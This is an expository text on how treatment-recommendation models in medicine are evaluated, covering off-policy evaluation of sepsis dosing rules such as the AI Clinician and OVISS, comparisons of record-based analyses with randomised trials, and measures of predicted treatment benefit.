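The number of patients who followed a rule throughout their treatment falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the rule half the time at each of ten steps, the share of patients who follow it throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten of them. If two of the ten died, the estimated mortality would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. If doctors agreed with the rule 90% of the time at each step, about 3,500 patients would follow it throughout.

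The effective sample size expresses how much information the weighted patients provide:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

It equals the number of followers when their weights are equal, and is smaller otherwise. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use it to judge when importance sampling is reliable for ventilator settings. Gottesman and colleagues count patients with any weight at all, which can only make the sample look larger. Even so, they found very few in their test data:

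| Rule | Patients with any weight | Average stay (four-hour steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 25 of 3,855 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common choice in each situation | 167 of 3,855 | 6 |
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |

The patients whose treatment matched a rule were also unusual, because treatment is more likely to match a rule over 15 hours than over two days. With a weighted method, a rule of never giving fluids or blood pressure drugs appeared to outperform every other rule tested, including the doctors' actual care. Only patients whom doctors had never needed to give either treatment counted towards this rule's estimate.

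### The AI Clinician

The best-known treatment rule of this kind is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States.

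They used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 groups, or "states", and divided each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 combinations. They then estimated from the Boston records how often each combination led from one state to another, ignoring transitions seen fewer than five times. An algorithm found the combination in each state that maximised the expected score, with survival counted as +100 and death as −100.

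They repeated this 500 times with different groupings and used weighted importance sampling on held-out Boston patients to select the best rule. In the separate national data, they estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The rule recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones.

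These values can be converted into approximate death rates, since the study discounted rewards by 1% per step and patients in the Boston data had about 14 steps. The doctors' value corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the national data, while the AI Clinician's corresponds to between 1% and 2%. It is hard to believe that any change in dosing could reduce mortality that much, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years.

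### The critics and the reply

Gottesman and colleagues had published their warnings five months earlier, using the same Boston database and a similar model. Three of them, including Komorowski, also worked on the AI Clinician. The team had also found the recommendations unstable. When they sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting rules agreed on only 26% of treatment choices.

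Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician study's own results, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' care in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling barely tests a rule on the hard cases. If doctors treat a dying patient and the rule recommends something else, the death lowers the estimated value of the doctors' care but hardly lowers the rule's.

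They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, using one-hour steps. For one patient, it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also objected that four-hour steps can make it hard to tell cause from effect, as daily steps could in the London ventilation study. If a vasopressor brings very low blood pressure back to normal within one step, the model may learn to give the drug to patients whose pressure is already normal.

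In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied, reasonably, that a different model trained on about a third as many patients could not show whether their results were reproducible, and that one patient's chart proves little. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse and called them a compromise given the available data.

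Their defence of the estimated benefit is less convincing. They explained that the no-drug rule scored well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have gained from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. But a rule that recommends a lot of treatment can still be evaluated on unusually healthy patients, such as those with short stays.

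They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That may be enough to learn about a single decision, but if doctors choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each of two successive steps, only 1 patient in 400 receives it both times. To use every patient's record, the study had assumed that the rule would choose other treatments 1% of the time. The extra records add little information, because a single departure from the recommended treatment typically cuts a patient's weight more than 2,000-fold if the 1% is shared equally among the other 24 options.

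As further support, they simulated patients under the doctors' usual treatment and got a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, but not that it can predict the results of a different rule. The two sides were closer on clinical use than their tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the tool was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and needed prospective testing.

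### Later tests of the AI Clinician

Researchers developed the system further but kept evaluating it in much the same way. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced "AI Clinician II" and reported that it beat both the original and the doctors on three off-policy estimates. The study limited patients' importance ratios to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, a range so wide that one patient could still dominate the result. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians respond to recommendations from a rebuilt version, which had a similar estimated value on held-out data. It notes that reliable benchmarks were still hard to find because newer methods also depended on off-policy evaluation.

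*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits such estimates because a rule of withholding treatment from critically ill patients could score very well. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from these patients, so most of the patients who died would have weights near zero.

When the AI Clinician first appeared, the research centre behind it, Imperial BRC (2018), said the next step was to try it in UK hospitals. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) describes an observational study of the system running in real time in intensive care, with a planned enrolment of 64. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. A study of that size could test whether the system works on a ward, but it is too small to show whether the system reduces deaths.

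### Plotting deaths against distance from the recommended dose

The AI Clinician study also plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the rule recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, which seems to show that the recommended doses were best.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a rule that chose doses at random and another that never treated anyone. Both produced similar U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves for all three rules were indistinguishable. For the never-treat rule, the distance from the recommendation is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses. The other two rules produced similar curves because most of their recommended doses were also close to zero on the scale of the plot.

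In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the plots averaged the difference over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little wrongly appeared to have followed the rule perfectly.

Adjusting for severity does not necessarily remove confounding. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a treatment rule whose goals come from clinical notes, and adjusts for age, organ failure, ventilation, lactate and a measure of shock. Greater distance from the rule's recommendations predicted higher hospital mortality, with a coefficient of 0.54, but so did greater distance from a random rule, with a coefficient of 0.24 (0.12 to 0.37). The evidence is somewhat better for days free of organ support, which distance from the proposed rule predicted and distance from the random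 rule did not. Every study that uses this kind of comparison should include a random rule to check for this problem.

### Vasopressin timing in septic shock

The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). The researchers developed a rule for patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low despite fluids and who are already receiving norepinephrine. The rule recommends each hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. They developed it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

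This decision is simpler than the AI Clinician's, with two options instead of 25, but the rule still differed greatly from practice. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule in the external data. The researchers also used weighted regression to compare hours in which care agreed with the rule with hours in which it differed. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital, but the result depended on the analysis:

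| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Adding hospital and unit characteristics, one health system | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Giving later rewards slightly less importance | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

The odds ratio does not estimate how many patients would have lived if doctors had followed the rule throughout. Hidden confounding could also bias it. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, and the same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27. The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

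One of the study's checks for confounding was also weak. Its negative control outcome was whether death fell in an odd or even hour. Illness severity affects whether patients die but has no obvious connection with odd and even hours, so the check could easily miss confounding by severity.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise a different problem with the algorithm, which is its reward. It lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 when the norepinephrine dose fell, so over a stay of up to 120 hours, repeated dose reductions could outweigh the penalty for a death. They also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin only once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, because guidelines suggest considering it at 0.25 to 0.5. Outperforming rules that start vasopressin too late does not show that a complex model is necessary.

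They consider the apparent benefit larger than expected, since pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio exaggerates the change in risk when deaths are common. The reported E-value implies a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the trials' interval. However, those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug, while OVISS examined when to start it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review covering both OVISS and the trials, concludes that the best time to start remains uncertain.

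### Other recent sepsis rules

Evaluation is easier with fewer decisions. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) considers only two, the amount of fluid given at admission and four hours later, with three levels each time. It estimates the value of the resulting rule with a doubly robust method, after excluding the roughly 5% of patients who received a treatment with an estimated probability below 15%, which limits each patient's weight to about 44. But the exclusion can itself introduce bias, because it removes patients based on the treatment they received and keeps similar patients who received a more usual one.

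*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) again uses 25 dose combinations and judges its treatment rule partly by how often the rule agrees with doctors. High agreement makes a rule easier to evaluate and less likely to recommend reckless treatment, but a rule that copied every decision doctors made would score perfectly without improving any patient's treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend restricting rules to treatments that doctors often chose and staying close to existing practice. Developers can also let a rule offer several acceptable treatments, so that more patients' actual treatment matches it. They should report the effective sample size and apply the same estimator to a random rule and a never-treat rule. If either seems to beat the doctors, a high estimate for the new rule is not good evidence that it would help patients.

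Kalimouttou and colleagues say that OVISS requires randomised trials before it is used at the bedside. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the team plans to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

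## Comparing predictions with randomised trials

Developers can use a finished randomised trial to test whether an analysis of records recovers the trial's average effect. They can also use it to test a model's individual predictions, by checking whether patients with a larger predicted benefit gain more from treatment.

A model can match a trial's average treatment effect without identifying which patients benefit more, and it can also do the reverse. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in half of patients and does nothing for the rest. A model that predicts a 5-point benefit for everyone will match the trial's average, but it cannot help a doctor decide whom to treat. A model that predicts 20 points for the first half and 10 for the second will rank the two groups correctly, but its average prediction of 15 points will be three times the true average.

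### Two heart failure drugs in UK records

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, ran the first test on two drugs with known effects. Their patients had heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. In trials of such patients, beta-blockers reduced mortality and digoxin did not change it. The patient records came from a database covering about a fifth of the UK population and linked to hospital and death records.

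For each month over five years, the researchers compared patients who started the drug with eligible patients who did not, and followed both groups for two years. The beta-blocker analysis had 8,076 starters and 409,254 non-starters, and the digoxin analysis had 4,377 starters and 1,673,826 non-starters. The same person could enter in several months, so these are probably counts of entries rather than people.

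They adjusted for confounding in four ways. Matching paired each patient who started the drug with one who didn't but had been about equally likely to. Weighting and TMLE, the doubly robust method used in the London ventilation study, adjusted for the same 39 characteristics. The fourth method used a transformer to make predictions from each patient's whole earlier record, then used those predictions in a doubly robust estimate. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

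| Analysis | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Records, unadjusted | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Weighting | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
| TMLE | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
| Transformer | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

None of the four methods found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all of them made digoxin look harmful. For both drugs, weighting gave an estimate further from the trial's result than no adjustment did. The TMLE interval for digoxin is extremely narrow and far from the trial's result. Fan and colleagues caution against ranking the methods by these numbers, because each method's estimate applies to a slightly different group of patients.

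They then kept the patients' real characteristics but simulated who got treated and who died, with five recorded illnesses as the confounders. The true ratio was 0.61 and the unadjusted one was 1.20. All four methods came close, with estimates from 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers withheld two of the illnesses, thyroid disease and a chronic lung disease, the weighted estimate rose to 0.78 and the TMLE estimate to 0.75. The transformer's estimate stayed at 0.64, but its input was still the full record, including those two illnesses, so the result does not show that it can cope with missing information.

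The most likely explanation for the failure on real data is that the records omit much of what doctors knew. The standard grade of how much heart failure limits daily life was missing for more than 95% of patients, and heart rate was missing for more than half. Shishir Rao, who helped supervise the study, said in a statement from Oxford's Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health that computation cannot recover information that was never recorded.

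The simulation is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because doctors' real reasons for prescribing are more complicated than five diagnoses. The comparison was also unusually hard, because someone who starts a heart drug in a particular month may well have just got worse, while someone who does not start it may have been stable for years. Comparing people who start one drug with people who start another for the same illness removes part of that difference.

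Developers can test a finished predictor against a randomised trial by averaging its predicted effects over patients who meet the trial's entry criteria and comparing that average with the trial's result. A drug whose effect in the same disease is already known is a sensible first test. For example, if a predictor is wrong about the effect of beta-blockers in heart failure, its predictions for a newer heart failure drug deserve little trust.

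### When records and trials agree

Other comparisons have gone much better. In the largest single project, RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They chose trials that claims data had a fair chance of reproducing, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

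They measured agreement in several ways. One was whether both analyses supported the same conclusion about statistical significance. Another was whether the estimate from records fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. They also calculated the standardised difference,

z = (trial estimate − records estimate) / √(trial variance + records variance),

usually from logarithms of the ratios, and counted a value between −1.96 and 1.96 as agreement.

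| Measure | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Records estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference within limits | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Fan and colleagues report only 56% agreement for the same 32 trials because they require full agreement on statistical significance. The 75% figure also counts trials designed to show that one drug was no worse than another, where the records showed this but sometimes suggested that the drug was better.

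The correlations are sensitive to outliers, and dropping one or two outlying trials moved the overall figure anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. An imprecise analysis can also pass a test of agreement too easily. For DAPA-CKD, a kidney disease trial, the ratio was 0.80 in the records and 0.61 in the trial, but the result passed the standardised test because the interval from the records was wide (0.52 to 1.26).

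A trial counted as closely imitated only if claims data could capture its comparison treatment and outcome reasonably well and it had none of four features: starting treatment in hospital, first selecting people who responded to one of the drugs, stopping patients' usual treatment at randomisation, and a delayed effect. Wang and Schneeweiss devised this grouping after the fact, so the correlation of 0.93 may overstate the agreement. But according to a later review, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) also traced much of the disagreement to three of those features (all but the selection of responders).

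In IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, while analysis of the records gave 1.13, and both intervals excluded 1. Participants had to give up their existing maintenance treatment when they joined the trial, so some lost a drug that was working. This changed the question the trial answered, because its result includes the effect of withdrawing treatment, which people starting a drug in ordinary care do not experience.

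Confounding can explain other failures. SAVOR-TIMI compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found a ratio of 1.00. Patients in ordinary care don't take placebos, so the researchers used people starting an older, much cheaper class of drug as the comparison group, and got 0.81. Patients on the expensive drug may have been wealthier, and claims data contain little information about income. The result for PARADIGM-HF, the one heart failure trial in the set, also clearly differed between the trial (0.80) and the records (1.02), although design differences may have contributed.

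Agreement is lower across a wider range of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 comparisons from 49 studies and reports a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 in the 62 comparisons that imitated the trial most closely. On average, the ratio from records was 0.97 times the trial's, with no clear tendency in either direction. Large errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so it offers little reassurance about any single question. In almost every case the trial's result was already public when the analysts did their work, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration.

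Predictions made while a trial is still running are better evidence, because nobody can adjust the analysis to match the trial's results. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) presented seven such predictions in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, and six of the trials had reported results.

| Trial | Condition | Predicted from records | Trial result | Standardised difference |
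|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.7 |
| GRADE | Diabetes | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | −2.6 |
| SEPRA | Diabetes | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | −0.8 |
| SOUL | Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | −0.1 |
| COBRRA-VTE | Blood clots | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | −2.1 |

Four of the six predictions were within the limits. PRONOUNCE stopped early, and its interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. The prediction for SOUL is the most impressive, because adjustment moved the ratio in the records from 0.54 to within 0.01 of the trial's result. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE fell outside the limits even though Wang and Schneeweiss had classed its design as a close imitation of the trial's, so good design does not guarantee agreement.

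### Scoring predicted benefit

Testing individual predictions is harder, because even a trial never shows which patients benefited. In 2018, van Klaveren and colleagues proposed the c-for-benefit as a way around this. An analyst first uses the model to predict each trial patient's benefit, meaning the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. The analyst then pairs each treated patient with an untreated one whose predicted benefit is nearly the same. The pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, −1 if only the treated patient did, and 0 if their outcomes matched.

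The analyst then compares every pair with every other pair whose observed benefit differs. The c-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit, with ties in predicted benefit counted as half. Random predictions score 0.5 on average.

The maximum score is 1, but even a perfect model usually scores far less, because a pair's observed benefit depends mostly on chance. In a hypothetical trial, treatment lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20% in half of patients and leaves it at 20% in the rest. In the first half, 24% of pairs have an observed benefit of +1 and 14% have −1. In the second half, both figures are 16%. A model that predicts every patient's true risks exactly would score only about 0.54. A score of 0.54 can therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how much the treatment's effect varies between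 patients.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applies this score to two large stroke trials. The International Stroke Trial randomised 19,435 patients to aspirin or no aspirin, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial randomised 21,106 to aspirin or a placebo. Because both trials assigned treatment at random, confounding could not explain any failure of the predictions.

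The 17 methods tested ranged from pairs of logistic regressions to neural networks. Each was trained on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested on the rest. The table shows selected results from the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months. The last column compares the predicted effects with the assumption that aspirin works equally well for everyone. A value near 1 is good, and a negative value means the model did worse than that assumption.

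| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Calibration score, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regressions for each arm | 0.541 | 0.502 | −1.70 |
| Separate random forests for each arm | 0.972 | 0.491 | −5.86 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.05 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | −0.01 |
| GANITE (neural network) | 0.519 | 0.512 | −1.87 |

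The random forests sorted their training patients almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test patients. Test scores across all 17 methods ranged from 0.491 to 0.524. With roughly 6,000 test patients, chance could shift a score by about 0.02 in either direction, so 15 of the methods are indistinguishable from guessing.

The two exceptions both use Bayesian regression trees, and the X-learner also had a respectable calibration score. These results might reflect real differences between the methods, but with 17 methods compared, they might equally be luck. When Chen and colleagues trained on one trial and tested on the other, with early death as the outcome, every method again did worse on the test patients than on the training patients.

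The same models predicted patients' outcomes well, so checking those predictions alone would have missed the failure.

A variant of the c-for-benefit uses modelled probabilities instead of matched patients. It gave the random forests a score of 0.616 on test patients, while the original c-for-benefit was at chance level. A measure that relies on modelled probabilities can score predictions higher simply because they vary a lot.

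### Was there anything to find?

Aspirin may help nearly everyone about equally, in which case even a perfect model would score 0.5. The trials cannot rule this out. Suppose 60% of patients die or become dependent, and the analyst splits the test group in half by predicted benefit, then compares aspirin's observed benefit in the two halves. With 6,000 test patients, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 75,000 test patients.

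This is a fair defence of the methods in general, since they might do better with a treatment whose effect varies widely. But if aspirin's effect hardly varies, a good method should predict nearly the same benefit for everyone. Most of the methods instead predicted that aspirin helped some patients and harmed others, and a doctor who relied on those predictions would have withheld it from people because of random noise.

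Chen and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a lack of variation in treatment effects is not the only reason the models fail. The researchers generated data for 20,000 patients with different treatment effects. Logistic regressions recovered the effects when the simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, but the causal forest and random forests did poorly. The models failed when given only characteristics unrelated to the treatment's effect. In a real trial, researchers don't know in advance which formula is right or whether they have recorded the characteristics that influence the treatment's effect.

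### Worse than predicting no effect

Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, asked how large the errors are as well as whether the order is right. They tested 16 models on 12 datasets from randomised experiments. They drew many biased samples from each dataset, 43,200 in all, for example by discarding most of the mildly ill patients who had received treatment. Treatment in these samples therefore depended on patients' characteristics, as it does in ordinary records. They trained the models on the biased samples and judged them on the full experiment.

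Because the true effects are unknown, Yu and Sun begin by expanding the average squared error. If τ is the true effect for patients with given characteristics and τ̂ is the predicted effect, then

E[(τ − τ̂)²] = E[τ²] + E[τ̂²] − 2E[τ × τ̂].

The first term is unknown but identical for every model, so leaving it out does not change their ranking. What remains is

Q = E[τ̂²] − 2E[τ × τ̂].

An analyst can calculate E[τ̂²] from the predictions. For the last term, randomisation lets the analyst replace τ with a stand-in. If half the patients received treatment, the stand-in is 2Y for each treated patient and −2Y for each untreated one, where Y is the outcome. These values are far from the true effect for individuals, but they average out to it among patients with the same characteristics.

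A model that predicts no effect for anyone has a Q of zero, so a model with a positive Q is worse than one that predicts no effect. In the example from the start of this section, the drug gives half of patients a 10-point benefit and the others none. Errors here are in squared percentage points.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Q |
|---|---|---|
| No effect for anyone | 50 | 0 |
| 5-point benefit for everyone | 25 | −25 |
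| 20-point benefit for the first half, 10-point harm for the second | 100 | 50 |

The last model ranks patients perfectly, so its c-for-benefit would be as high as possible. But it exaggerates the differences between them so much that predicting no effect would be more accurate, and it would lead a doctor to expect harm where there is none.

In the benchmark, 62% of the estimates had a larger error than a prediction of no effect. In datasets where at least one model beat that baseline, 80% of the estimates were still worse than assuming the same effect for everyone. The family of methods that includes doubly robust estimators outperformed the others only 30% of the time, despite their theoretical advantages.

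These percentages depend on the datasets and on how Yu and Sun drew the samples. They chose datasets for having real outcomes, not for resembling hospital records. But their framework assumes no hidden confounding, so prediction from real records could easily be harder. Zmysłowski and colleagues similarly found that published networks did worse on small simulated tumours than a forecast of no effect. An individualised model should at least have to predict better than a single average effect taken from a trial.

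### Predicting who does well and predicting who benefits

A model can predict how patients will do on a treatment without showing who should receive it. Suppose type A tumours have a 60% chance of responding to either of two chemotherapy regimens, while type B tumours have a 20% chance with the first regimen and 5% with the second. A model that predicts response to the first regimen will rank type A patients highest, even though only type B patients are more likely to respond to it than to the second.

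The distinction matters for a widely promoted result from Concr, a company that builds digital twins of cancer patients. *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer* (2026) tested the company's model, FarrSight, on patients in COMPASS, a non-randomised study of two chemotherapy regimens. The model predicted response to one of them, mFOLFIRINOX. In patients with the "basal-like" subtype, which has poor survival, the model's AUC (the c-statistic) was 72.3%, compared with 44.8% for the usual classification by tumour subtype.

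The reported test measured how well the model predicted response to mFOLFIRINOX. It did not measure whether the predicted responders would have done worse on the other regimen, and some of them may have had tumours that respond to almost any treatment. The test therefore cannot show that the model has the potential to identify the patients most likely to benefit from specific chemotherapies, as Cambridge Enterprise, an investor in Concr, says the results do.

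The test was also small, with 38 basal-like patients. The published percentages correspond to 25 correct predictions for FarrSight and 18 for the usual classification. Predicting that nobody would respond would have been correct for 21 patients, so the usual classification was a weak baseline. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), a review, describes the advantage as specific to a subgroup. FarrSight is available for research use only.

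Two other pancreatic cancer models come closer to addressing whether a patient would benefit more from one treatment than another. The French Institut national du cancer lists a study of a biomarker built from microscope images. Its developers fixed the cut-off in advance, then compared outcomes under two types of chemotherapy, partly in COMPASS patients. But doctors and patients had chosen the treatment, so confounding could create or hide a difference in outcomes.

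The ASCO Post's *AI Biomarker May Guide Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* describes a stronger design. The developers of PANCprAId, which also reads tissue slides, tested it in patients from a randomised trial of two regimens after surgery and found groups that differed in how much they gained from one regimen over the other. The quantity to look for in such a study is

(benefit in patients the model favours for treatment) − (benefit in the other patients).

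A large benefit in the first group alone proves little, because the second group may have gained just as much.

### Combining trials with records

Trials often exclude patients whom doctors must treat, so developers may want to combine trial data with patient records. The simplest way is to estimate the treatment's effects in the trial and apply them to the patients in the records. For example, the invented hospital drug described earlier lowers deaths by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. Its average benefit is therefore 6 points in a trial where 20% of patients are severe, and 7 points in the hospital, where 40% are.

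Voter and colleagues give the general version for building a predictor. Let X be everything needed to account for differences between the two groups of patients, and let X* be the shorter list of items that a doctor will enter. The predicted outcome under treatment a is

E[ E[Y | X, A = a, trial] | X* = x, records ].

The developer fits the inner model to trial patients who received treatment a, uses it to predict outcomes for everyone in the records, and averages those predictions among people with the same values of X*. The records do not need usable outcome data, but the trial must have included people like those in the records.

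A developer who trusts both sources can fit the inner model to the pooled data, which makes the estimates more precise. It is sensible to fit the model to each source separately first. If the two sets of predictions differ by more than chance would explain, pooling would carry one source's bias into the estimates.

*Cardiac glycosides Study Protocol* (2026) describes a planned Swedish study of digoxin that will use both approaches. The researchers will train a model on individual patient data from DIG, the main digoxin trial, and apply it to people in Swedish registries who meet the trial's criteria. A separate analysis will emulate a similar trial in patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter, whom DIG did not cover. This analysis will face the same confounding that all four methods failed to correct for in the UK records.

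The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes using a trial to correct an analysis of records. Analysts first imitate a completed trial using the records and measure how far their result is from the trial's. They then apply the same design to a question that no trial has answered, such as the effect in a new group of patients, and adjust for that error. If the records gave a ratio of 0.80 where the trial found 0.90, a new estimate of 0.75 would become about 0.84. The full method also accounts for the precision of each study and tries a range of possible errors.

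Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that nobody can test the key assumption that the error carries over from one question to the next. In their example, which moves from injected to oral semaglutide, even the direction of the error depended on the analysis. The standardised difference was +0.10 with weighting and −0.12 with matching. Both differences are small, so the change in direction mattered little in that case.

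The UK heart failure results suggest that a correction could mislead when the error is large. With matching, the records gave an estimate of 1.03 for beta-blockers, while the trials gave 0.69. Under Wang and Schneeweiss's procedure, analysts would stop there and look for the cause. If they instead applied the same correction to digoxin, the matched estimate would change from 1.29 to about 0.86, and a drug that has no effect on deaths would appear to save lives instead of appearing harmful.

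## Deciding whether a model may guide care

Good results on past records do not reveal what doctors will do when a model's predictions appear on their screens, or whether patients will be better off. The average gain from introducing a model is

share of patients whose treatment changes × average benefit of the change for those patients.

If their assumptions hold, the methods in earlier sections can estimate the benefit of changing a patient's treatment, but not how many patients' treatment will change, because that depends on whether doctors open the predictions, believe them and act on them. Doctors may also overrule the model in just the cases where it is right, which would make the benefit smaller than the estimate from the records.

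### How a harmful model can look accurate

Releasing a model and checking that its predictions stay accurate is not a safe test, because they can stay accurate while the model's use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ordinary risk models. In its main example, a hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worse prognosis, respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help more.

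In a hypothetical example, six-month survival for patients with slow-growing tumours is 70% with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, radiotherapy raises it from 20% to 40%. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to predict 70% survival for the first group and 40% for the second.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survived before the model | Survived after the model |
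|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 70% | 350 (all treated) | 350 (all treated) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 (all treated) | 100 (none treated) |
| All | 1,000 | | 550 | 450 |

The new policy causes 100 extra deaths within six months. Yet the model's c-statistic rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients with the lower predictions now die more often.

A calibration check would detect the change, since 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive instead of the predicted 40%. But the hospital could easily mistake this for a change in its patients and update the prediction to 20%. The updated model would be perfectly calibrated and still have a c-statistic of 0.75, but it would give doctors even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

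Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that such a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after its release. In that case, either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. A model that improves care should therefore become less well calibrated after its release.

A change in the c-statistic can reveal harm, but only to someone who knows how doctors treated patients before the model arrived:

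| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the c-statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

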